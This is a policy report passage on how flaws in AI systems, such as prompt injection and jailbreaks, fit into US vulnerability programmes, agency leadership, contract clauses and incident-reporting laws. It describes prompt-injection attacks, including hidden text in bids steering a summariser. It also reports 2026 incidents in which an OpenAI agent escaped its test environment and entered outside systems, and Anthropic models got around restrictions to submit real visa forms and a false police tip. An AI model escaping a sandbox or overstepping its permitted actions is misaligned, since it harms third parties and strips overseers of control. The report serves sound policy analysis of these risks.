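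The CVE Program also nearly stopped in April 2025. CISA extended MITRE's contract only a day before it was due to expire. Members of the CVE Board proposed moving the programme to a private CVE Foundation. They argued that a resource used by companies and governments around the world should not depend on one government, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025).

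CISA opposes this, arguing that private owners would have conflicts of interest and might put shareholders ahead of national security. It has agreed to look at "potential mechanisms for diversified funding". The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* suggests a compromise in which other countries would help pay for a global catalogue with more inclusive governance.

Officials told the CVE Board in January 2026 that there would be no funding cliff, so the immediate danger seems to have passed. But the programme still depends on a single sponsor. If AI flaws were added to the CVE list and the contract lapsed, prompt injections would stop getting new IDs, as would every other kind of flaw.

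CISA reportedly laid off more than 1,000 people and lost nearly $500 million in funding in 2025, according to SC Media (2026). Acting director Nick Andersen maintains that the agency is still highly functional, and in September 2026 he said it was preparing to take on 250 recruits once they received final clearance. Even if all of them start, they will replace at most a quarter of those laid off. Lawmakers have also raised concerns about plans to cut hundreds more jobs, according to an ITPro headline.

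These losses matter more for AI flaws than the size of the MITRE contract does, because when a flaw's record is unclear, an official has to decide whether the flaw counts, call the developer and judge whether a partial safeguard is good enough.

### CISA's "Quality Era" and NIST's request for ideas

CISA published a framework for the CVE Program on 22 September 2026. It calls the past decade a "Growth Era", in which the programme recruited more organisations to issue IDs, and the present a "Quality Era", in which records should become more reliable. CISA divides quality into governance, participation, technical systems and the content of records. It suggests measures for each, such as how quickly the programme makes decisions, how often its systems fail, what share of records meet set criteria, and how many need correction after publication.

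CISA set no targets or deadlines. In ITPro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*, Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck calls phrases such as "high-quality records" subjective and asks what error rate is acceptable, how complete a record should be, and how quickly organisations should respond to submissions. Matt Hartman of the Merlin Group, however, told SC Media that the framework was a meaningful step towards showing defenders whether a flaw is exploitable and what it affects.

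Press accounts of the framework mention AI only as a tool that speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities, but the measures could also affect how flaws in AI systems are recorded. The EchoLeak record would probably score poorly on a test of completeness because it has a dash instead of a version number. If CISA ranked CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) by such a test, a company would have a small incentive not to record flaws in its hosted assistants. CISA could avoid this by setting separate criteria for hosted services.

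On 12 August 2026, NIST published a request for information on modernising its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) "in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", and took comments until 13 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, the request has 30 questions, including which tasks NIST can leave to AI, which need human review, and how the NVD could connect better with disclosure programmes and vendors' advisories.

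The seven headings in NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* cover managing, sharing, ranking and repairing vulnerabilities, data standards, development processes and the NVD's future. None is about flaws in AI systems. NIST's closest question is whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient for an AI-driven environment, which ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) highlights for standards developers. A commenter could answer that CVSS cannot score jailbreaks sensibly, but NIST did not ask that directly.

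*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, written by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem. Its case to NIST starts from the concern that AI-driven threats outpace traditional vulnerability management. CISA shares this concern, which is about AI as a source of attacks on other software.

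### Whether strained programmes could absorb AI flaws

AI-specific flaws make up very little of the CVE list. Maugeri counted about 670 over five years, fewer than the list gains in two days at this autumn's pace. Even if ten times that number were added in 2026 alone, they would make up less than 7 per cent of the year's records.

Creating more prompt injection records would cost the government little, since many CNAs are companies that pay their own staff. The bottleneck is enrichment, where the workload depends on the kind of product. Analysts spend most of their time on product names, which take longest when NIST's dictionary does not yet include the product. A flaw in a new AI library therefore needs a great deal of work, while a flaw in a hosted assistant hardly needs a product list.

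Jailbreak reports would take much more work because they need repeated testing. NVD analysts work from published documents and do not have to test anything. If one analyst needed a working day to reproduce each jailbreak and compare it with known methods, a thousand reports would occupy four or five people for a year. Nobody knows how many reports would come in, and CISA and NIST have few staff to spare.

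The programmes would not need better severity scoring before including AI flaws, since scoring is already unreliable. The Department of Commerce OIG had two of its own cybersecurity specialists score each of 69 flaws using CVSS, and the two assessments matched completely for only eight. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check their scores, so they may well do better. Still, when specialists disagree this often, Microsoft and NIST's disagreement over EchoLeak looks less like a problem specific to AI.

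Some of the strain can also be reduced. NIST processes emailed updates to its product dictionary by hand, and it is building a console so that vendors can submit entries themselves. The inspector general estimated that cutting back on severity scoring would free about $800,000 over two years. NIST is also developing V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records, and it scheduled a webinar in September on early results from an AI agent already in use at the NVD (NIST, 2026).

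Automation will probably help most with product names, where an analyst can check the answer against the vendor's documents. It may help less with judgement. When the inspector general's office gave the scoring exercise to an AI model, the results were about as inconsistent as those of its staff. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* warns that an AI tool could produce wrong version ranges at scale, which scanners would then accept as correct. It adds that attackers can influence the text of CVE descriptions, which would expose the tool to prompt injection, as with Gold Eagle's software. The post asks NIST to publish error rates and label which fields a person has reviewed.

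Limited capacity is therefore a good reason to keep jailbreaks out of the NVD until someone has the staff to test them, but not to exclude prompt injections in named products, which the programmes already process in small numbers.

### Whether a new programme would take the same staff

A new programme does not necessarily have separate staff. When CISA set up Vulnrichment alongside the NVD, both programmes ended up with the same contractor. A new database of AI flaws would recruit from a similar pool of people who can process vulnerability reports, and much of that experience is concentrated in a few contractors and research centres.

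The skills only partly overlap, though. An NVD analyst reads advisories, classifies weaknesses and builds product names. Checking a jailbreak takes someone who can run a model repeatedly, interpret the success rate and recognise an old method that has been reworded. NIST would be more likely to find such people in university AI groups than among its enrichment contractors. Handing the system to a university, as H.R. 9333 allows, would make them easier to find. The overlap is greater among coordinators, who persuade vendors to act and agree a publication date with them, and among the officials who supervise the work.

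Money is the more serious conflict. Since 2024 the NVD has run partly on leftover NIST funds and on the discretionary budget of the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. H.R. 9333 provides no funds. If NIST gave the AI database to the same laboratory, the two databases would compete for that discretionary budget every year, and the newer programme would have Congress's instruction behind it, whereas no statute mentions the NVD by name.

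A new programme would also be slow to start. NIST needed about six months after signing a contract to train a team for work it had been doing for almost two decades. For AI flaws, it would first have to decide what the work is. An appropriation would spare the NVD most of the cost but would not shorten that delay. Until a new programme opened, reports of jailbreaks would still go to the companies or to CERT/CC.

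## Who must fix an AI flaw, and which agency should lead

Whoever receives a report of an AI flaw has to find someone who can change the system. For a flaw in a backup plugin, that is the vendor. But an AI product may combine parts controlled by four or five different organisations, and the company whose name is on it may be unable to change the model inside.

### What each organisation can change

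A developer trains the model. A host runs the model on its own servers or offers the files for download. Another company may fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular job. An application builder connects it to documents and tools, and a customer, such as a federal agency, uses the finished product. One company often fills several of these roles.

| Organisation | What it can change | What it cannot change |
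| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The model's training, and the filters on any version it runs itself | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| Host | Filters, access and logs on its own servers, and which versions it offers | What the model has learned, unless the host is also the developer |
| Company that adapts the model | Its own adapted copy | The original, or copies already in customers' hands |
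| Application builder | The product's instructions, data, tools and approval steps, and the choice of model | A hosted model that another company runs |
| Agency that uses the product | What the product may read, who may use it, and whether to switch it off | Anything inside the product |

The builder and the agency can do a lot about prompt injection without the developer's help by limiting what an assistant reads and sends. They can do less about jailbreaks, because the harm is in the answer and any filter they add will catch only some of these answers.

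Evidence about AI flaws is scattered, as is control over AI systems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* reports that a March 2026 NIST study found that logs are fragmented across the infrastructure AI systems run on, and that organisations have few ways to share information about incidents.

### A weakness in an open-weight model

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model. A second company trains a copy further on old procurement documents, and a federal contractor builds that copy into a tool that summarises bids for an agency. A year later, a researcher finds that text laid out in a certain way makes the original model obey whatever instruction comes next. A company bidding for work could hide such text in its proposal and get a flattering summary.

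The researcher can report the weakness to the developer, and probably to the CERT Coordination Center. The developer and the site that hosts the model's files can each post a warning on the download page. Neither is likely to know who is running a copy, because people can download the files without signing a contract and pass them on. The company that adapted the model will learn of the weakness only if it still checks that page. The contractor depends on that company to pass on the warning, unless the contractor knows which model the company started from, and the agency depends on the contractor.

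The developer can retrain the model and publish a corrected version, but this doesn't change existing copies. The second company would have to repeat its training on the new version, and the contractor would have to test and install the result. If the second company has closed or stopped supporting its version, the contractor must do the retraining itself or choose another model. The contractor also has quicker options that don't depend on either company, such as stripping hidden text from bids before the model reads them or having an official compare each summary with the bid.

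Any copy of a flawed model that nobody replaces can stay flawed, including versions that other companies have adapted and renamed. Further training may have removed the weakness from some of them and made it worse in others, so a warning about the original model is not enough to identify the affected products, and someone has to test each one.

If the contractor's tool had used a model hosted on the developer's servers, the developer could have added a filter or changed the model within a day, fixing the flaw for every customer at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Copilot, for all customers this way, although months after researchers reported it. But customers of a hosted model depend on the developer's willingness to act, and a hurried change can break a tool that worked the day before. With an open-weight model, a skilled contractor can make its own repair even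 if the developer refuses.

Whether a model is hosted or open-weight also affects what counts as a security problem. Sean McGregor, who directs the AI Incident Database, suggested at a NIST workshop that misuse becomes a security incident when someone gets a hosted model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse. If the owner of an open-weight copy has trained the refusals out of it, there is no safeguard left to bypass, so by the same reasoning the same harmful request to that copy would be misuse but not a security incident.

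The NSA and allied agencies have published guidance that bears on the notification problem. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the agencies advise organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, and to consider contract terms such as audit rights and a written division of security responsibilities. The guidance also covers the AI bill of materials, an inventory of the components in an AI product. A contractor with an accurate inventory would know to look for warnings about the original model, but would still have to read them.

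### What NIST's workshop found

NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 also addressed the problem of divided control. According to ExecutiveGov, its report, published in November as NIST Internal Report 8621, found that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may hold the technical records and the ability to repair a system. The government's purchasing channels may also limit what a customer can learn during an incident. In the bid example, the agency has a contract with the contractor but perhaps not with the company that adapted the model or the developer that trained it.

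Participants wanted contracts to deal with this beforehand through audit rights, incident-reporting requirements for vendors, and commitments about evidence. They also stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside dependencies.

Two speakers whose abstracts appear in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) argue that AI does not need entirely new procedures. Kyriakos Lambros of the AI security company Zenity says that AI is not just IT, but that organisations need not start again. He argues that each phase of ordinary incident response still applies but has one specific weak point. Investigation, for example, fails if nobody recorded before the incident the conditions needed to reproduce the system's behaviour. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, calls the work "the same planning cycle applied to a new set of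 assets".

Saul's examples show how containment differs in practice. Responders may have to choose between stopping an AI agent halfway through a task, returning to an earlier version of the model, and cutting off a collection of documents that other systems need. In the bid example, an earlier version would not help because the weakness was in the original model. The contractor would have to cut off the tool's access to the documents. Saul adds that recovery needs the engineers who know how the model was made, many of whom have never taken part in an incident response. For an open-weight model, those engineers may work for a company that has never heard of the customer.

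Investigators need the prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but these may contain sensitive information. MeriTalk reported that participants also raised this conflict. The bids in the example would contain competitors' prices. A contractor could restrict access to those logs or delete them early, but early deletion would leave investigators nothing to examine.

NIST plans to form a community of interest on AI incidents and a task group on monitoring and containing agents. The road map sets no deadlines, so for now what a vendor must disclose depends more on contracts than on NIST guidance.

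### What federal contracts now require

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, issued a contract clause on large language models in September 2026, after NIST's workshop but before the workshop report. The clause took effect on 19 October. It applies when language-model functionality is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The bid-summarising tool would meet both conditions.

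Under the clause, the contractor is responsible even if it does not control the underlying model, as The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. It must notify the government of several kinds of event:

- adding or replacing a model, 30 days in advance
- a provider's decision to retire a model, within five business days of the provider's own notice
- a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance, within seven days
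- an incident that may affect government data, within 72 hours of discovery, with daily updates until it is over

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* is the source for the seven-day rule. These duties are stronger than anything the AI bills would impose on a seller of ordinary AI tools, but they concern changes and incidents. The weakness in the bid tool was there from the start, and perhaps nobody has attacked the tool by the time the researcher announces it, so the contractor may have no clear duty to tell the agency.

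If a bidder then used the weakness, the 72-hour rule would probably apply, because a manipulated summary damages the integrity of government data. A jailbreak that got the same tool to write instructions for attacking someone else might not trigger the rule, because it would leave the government's data intact.

The 30-day rule could also slow a repair, since installing a corrected model may count as replacing the model. The clause has separate rules for emergency changes, which should cover urgent cases.

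GSA had considered spreading the responsibility more widely. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the June draft named four roles in the supply chain, including the model's developer, and attached a companion clause to each. The final version passes obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data. FedScoop reports that Bruce Andrews of NVIDIA had argued for this over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it has an interest in the outcome.

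The final rule is reasonable for a developer that gives its model away. Such a developer has no contract with the government, makes no money from the sale, and may not know that the tool exists. But it is also the organisation best placed to retrain the original model, and it has no obligation to the agency. Nor does the company that adapted the model, if it never handled the agency's data. The contractor has to manage this through its own supplier agreements, and it may have little bargaining power over the developers of free software.

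Under the clause, models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data are exempt from the provisions on foreign control that contractors must pass down the chain. Open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights, are not exempt. The distinction also matters for repair, because only someone who has the training data can search it for poisoned material.

Agencies get some of the evidence the workshop's participants wanted. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a system which retrieves documents or acts in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, with an audit trail for administrators. The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. Suspension is the agency's most dependable power over a flaw that nobody upstream will fix, though it means doing without the tool.

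This applies only to contracts that GSA's rules govern, and to older contracts only if a contracting officer adds the clause. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations and has not yet followed it with formal rulemaking.

### The agencies with a claim

Congress has not put any agency in charge of flaws in AI systems. Five bodies have partial claims to that role, based on presidential orders, the AI Action Plan or programmes they already run.

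NIST's claim to lead comes largely from the Action Plan. As Raunak and Cihon (2026) reminded the workshop in *AI Incident Management*, the plan put NIST in charge of bringing AI into standards and frameworks for incident response. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute, works on evaluating AI models and produced the March study of monitoring.

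CISA already sponsors the CVE Program, coordinates disclosure through VINCE and gives orders to civilian agencies. Contractors reporting an incident under the GSA clause use a CISA form, so CISA will hear about some attacks on AI products whichever agency leads. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, insisted in June that the agency was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the President's executive order on AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which also reported that key experts on AI security were among the staff who had left.

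Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) reported that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models, while the Office of the National Cyber Director led early calls with companies. An industry source told Axios that cuts at CISA had made it harder to know whom to give threat information to. This is one anonymous account, but that difficulty would be serious for someone reporting an AI flaw, since no published guidance covers where to report a jailbreak.

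The NSA protects military and classified networks and has deep technical expertise. AlterNet's *Top government cybersecurity agency 'left behind' with no access to key software* relays Axios's reporting that the NSA was testing Mythos while CISA had no access to it. The Treasury's claim to lead is based on Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, although CISA and the CERT Coordination Center handle Gold Eagle's cases.

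The newest body with a claim to lead is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

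CISA is not on the list, as Eric Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after the announcement. It was still missing a month later, when *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could struggle in its work with critical infrastructure operators without it. The task force is due to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, so it could still ask for the agency's advice. But none of the programmes that record vulnerabilities, rank them or order their repair belongs to an agency whose head chairs or vice-chairs the group.

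The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned the President's science advisers to study risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third could cover who must fix a flawed model. The charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should have to notify the government when someone tries to get around their safeguards.

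Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but objected that nobody knew what authority the role would have, or whether it included setting safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. In any case, a temporary group cannot run a reporting programme, though it could recommend an agency to do so.

### What H.R. 9363 would settle

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give NIST's centre a basis in law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, the same day as the flaw-reporting bill H.R. 9333. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0.

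The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The House Science Committee records that it did add work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research.

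The centre would run voluntary, confidential evaluations of advanced models and assess weaknesses such as data leakage and people copying a model by querying it, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*. It would also coordinate advice from intelligence and defence agencies. Modern Action notes that the centre could not regulate companies.

If the bill passed, a future administration would find it harder to close the centre or change its purpose, and companies would know which civilian body to approach for testing. Together with H.R. 9333, which would put NIST in charge of flaw reports in consultation with CISA, the bill would make NIST the lead agency for measuring and recording AI flaws. Neither bill would let NIST order anyone to fix a flaw, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

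The confidentiality provisions could cause trouble in a case like the bid tool. PolicyRisk's summary mentions protecting shared information from public disclosure and from use by regulators. Developers will want this protection before they hand over an unreleased model. But if the centre found the weakness during a confidential evaluation, it might be unable to warn the contractor unless the developer agreed. Congress could prevent this by requiring developers to let the centre pass on details of serious flaws after a fixed time.

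### A standards body, a defender or an intelligence agency

The case for NIST as lead is that the hardest questions about AI flaws are still how to define and measure them. There is no agreement on when a jailbreak becomes a vulnerability or what success rate makes it serious, and without it a reporting programme will collect records that cannot be compared. Companies may also be more open with NIST because it cannot punish them. In the bid example, NIST's staff could download the open-weight model, reproduce the weakness and then test adapted copies, work that no other candidate agency has an obvious mandate to do.

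NIST is badly placed to act quickly, however. Its workshop report took about six months to appear and set no deadlines, and its vulnerability database fell far behind even on routine work. NIST can publish a finding about the model but cannot order an agency to stop using the bid tool.

CISA could direct every civilian agency to ask its contractors whether their products contain the model, and to restrict those that do until someone has tested them. It also has contacts among the power companies, water utilities and hospitals that may run other copies. Saul's view that AI incidents need the same planning cycle as other incidents supports choosing an agency that already runs one. But CISA has lost many of the people who would have to judge whether a model's weakness is serious, and its existing rules work best when there is a patch to install.

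The NSA's advantage is its knowledge of attackers. It might learn that a foreign company was planting text in bids before any researcher had found the weakness, and its staff have worked directly with the most capable models. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into other people's systems, so it has a reason to keep a useful weakness secret, and researchers and foreign companies would have a reason not to report one to it. Even if it wanted to warn the contractor, its information might be classified. The NSA's published guidance on supply chains and disclosure shows that it can work openly with civilian agencies, which is a reason to include it as an adviser.

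The bid example supports dividing the work. Someone must first receive the report and reach the companies down the chain, which CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already do for ordinary software. Someone must then test the model and its adapted copies, which suits NIST's centre. A broader House draft from June 2026 would pair CISA and NIST to help maintainers of open-source software find and repair flaws, partly through controlled access to advanced models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). NIST, CISA and the NSA have also worked together on voluntary guidance for incident response.

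Dividing the work this way requires a written rule about who warns the contractor, or each agency may assume that the other has done it. It also depends on CISA hiring people who understand AI models. If CISA cannot hire them, NIST would be the safer place to receive reports, because H.R. 9333 would let NIST give the job to a university that has such people. The task force could recommend either arrangement in February, but CISA has no seat on it to explain what the agency can still do.

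## Whether reporting should be voluntary or compulsory

Whichever agency leads on AI flaws can act only on the ones it hears about. The federal programmes that collect flaws all rely on voluntary reports. CISA's disclosure programme and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse work this way, as would the database proposed in H.R. 9333. By contrast, some laws already require companies to report incidents, and other such laws take effect in early 2027.

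Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make a bank's AI assistant leak customers' files, and tells the company that sells the assistant. No incident has occurred yet, and in the United States the seller can usually keep the flaw secret. If a thief later uses the same trick, the bank will probably have to report the incident, but the seller may still have no duty to warn the other banks that use its assistant.

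Executive Order 14409, which set up Gold Eagle, does not rule out compulsory reporting. Its bar on mandatory licensing, as published in the Federal Register, applies only to the section on early government access to models and does not mention reporting.

### Laws that require reports of incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

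- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher's report of a new jailbreak therefore does not trigger a reporting requirement. An attack that uses the jailbreak would normally have to be reported only if it caused harm on that scale.

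New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. All of these laws address severe risks from the most advanced models and were not written for cases such as an unexploited flaw in an office assistant.

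The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The fine would be up to $1 million, and each day of delay would count as a separate violation. Its list of reportable incidents resembles California's, but includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

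The July text does not define "loss of control". A developer has arguably lost control of its AI agent if an attacker takes it over using planted text, so on that reading a prompt injection would be reportable once someone had used it. A jailbreak is harder to fit under the term because the model is still answering its user. Members of the public could report incidents through the same confidential channel, but the department would have to review developers' reports and not the public's.

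The bill is a long way from becoming law. It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on to the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July version would have replaced state laws on frontier safety, but the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has proposed putting incident reporting in a separate bill, which he thinks would attract more support from both parties, PYMNTS reported.

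Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a separate federal rule will require all but the smaller companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The White House was reviewing the final rule in October, and it will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A prompt injection that emptied a hospital's patient files would qualify as a substantial incident. The hospital would have to report it, but may not know what went wrong inside its AI assistant.

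### Laws that require reports of flaws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further because it requires manufacturers to report the flaw itself. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) had flagged the deadline for security teams in May. American companies that sell in the EU have the same duty.

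The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not a programmer made a mistake. A prompt injection in a named product should therefore be reportable once there is reliable evidence of an attack. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, would not have triggered the duty to report, because there are no reports that attackers used it before Microsoft fixed it.

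The Act has two limits that matter for AI. It covers products and the remote processing they depend on, so an assistant built into installed software is more likely to be covered than a chatbot that people use only through a website. It also defines exploitation as malicious use of a flaw in a system without the owner's permission, so jailbreaking an open-weight model on one's own computer would not count, whatever the person does with the answers.

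China's rule is the broadest. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The state can therefore learn of flaws before they are fixed. The regulations predate today's chatbots and do not settle whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability, though they would probably cover a prompt injection that leaks files from a named product.

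| Rule | What companies must report | Prompt injection that nobody has used | Prompt injection that attackers have used | Jailbreak of several companies' models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Critical safety incidents | No | Only in extreme cases | Only in extreme cases |
| FRONTIER Act (July text, not law) | Critical safety incidents | No | Possibly, as a loss of control | Only in extreme cases |
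| Federal critical infrastructure rule (expected 2027) | Substantial cyber incidents | No | Yes, if the damage to the operator is substantial | No, unless it leads to such an incident |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | No | Yes, if the Act covers the product | Doubtful |
| China's 2021 regulations | Flaws in network products | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

None of these rules requires outside researchers to report anything to an American agency. Their reporting would remain voluntary even if Congress passed a strict law for developers.

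### How late the AI companies were in 2026

The case for compulsory reporting rests mainly on incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other people's systems. In July an OpenAI agent, running on two of the company's models, escaped from its test environment and entered several outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test.

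Five days is not long, but the victim had to go public first. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more cases, often weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them.

Anthropic's disclosure in October came after a longer delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It sent one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, about five months after the first. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems had not been compromised.

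Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers several such cases. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

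This evidence only partly supports a reporting duty. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip even though California's SB 53 would not have required it to, since nobody was hurt. A 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that something has happened. If Anthropic took months to notice what its model had done, a deadline would have saved little time. Developers would also need to log what their agents do and check the logs promptly, which is closer to the monitoring that NIST has been studying than to a reporting rule.

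There is also no way to count the incidents that companies noticed but never disclosed. Outsiders found some of them first, which suggests that there are others.

The White House responded within a day. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It warned: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called disclosure and repair a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but gave no penalties or means of enforcement.

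The task force's reporting mandate came in a statement, which does not have the force of law. The government could refuse to buy from a company that ignored it, or look for a breach of an existing statute, but it is unclear what it could do about the failure to report as such. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a reporting process. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. The mandate covers only incidents, so a developer that knew of a dangerous jailbreak nobody had used would not have to report it.

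### What voluntary disclosure has achieved in software

The best evidence for voluntary reporting comes from ordinary software. American law did not require vendors to report most of the flaws on the CVE list. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes how companies voluntarily shared what they knew with the FBI and other agencies when Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telecoms networks. The firm credits this sharing with containing the hackers in the United States and helping to warn 80 other countries. Wiley Rein advises companies that prefer voluntary sharing, but the FBI has also praised the cooperation.

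Software vendors disclose flaws partly because researchers set deadlines and customers expect it. Much of this pressure also exists for AI flaws that outsiders can find. Anyone with an account can discover a jailbreak and, at some legal risk, publish it.

Outsiders largely cannot see what happens inside an AI company's tests. No outside researcher could have watched Anthropic's model fill in visa forms, and the State Department had no obvious reason to suspect an AI system. Compulsory reporting would therefore add most for incidents during training, testing and internal use, and less for flaws in released products.

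### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies that share information voluntarily depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for legal protection. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the law shields companies from liability and antitrust claims. It also exempts the information they share from public-records requests, preserves any trade-secret or privileged status it has, and limits how federal agencies may use it.

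Without those protections, a lawyer might reasonably tell a company to say nothing, because a detailed warning about a break-in could reach a competitor, a journalist or a customer who wants to sue.

The statute's definition of a threat indicator includes a security vulnerability, so a company can share a prompt injection that nobody has used yet, provided it does so for a cybersecurity purpose. It is less clear whether the definition covers jailbreaks, because the law describes security controls as protecting an information system and the information in it, while a model's refusals mostly protect people outside the system.

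In incidents like Anthropic's, the addresses an agent used and the weakness it exploited look like threat indicators, but an account of how the developer trained the agent and why it ignored its instructions does not. Investigators would probably find that account more useful.

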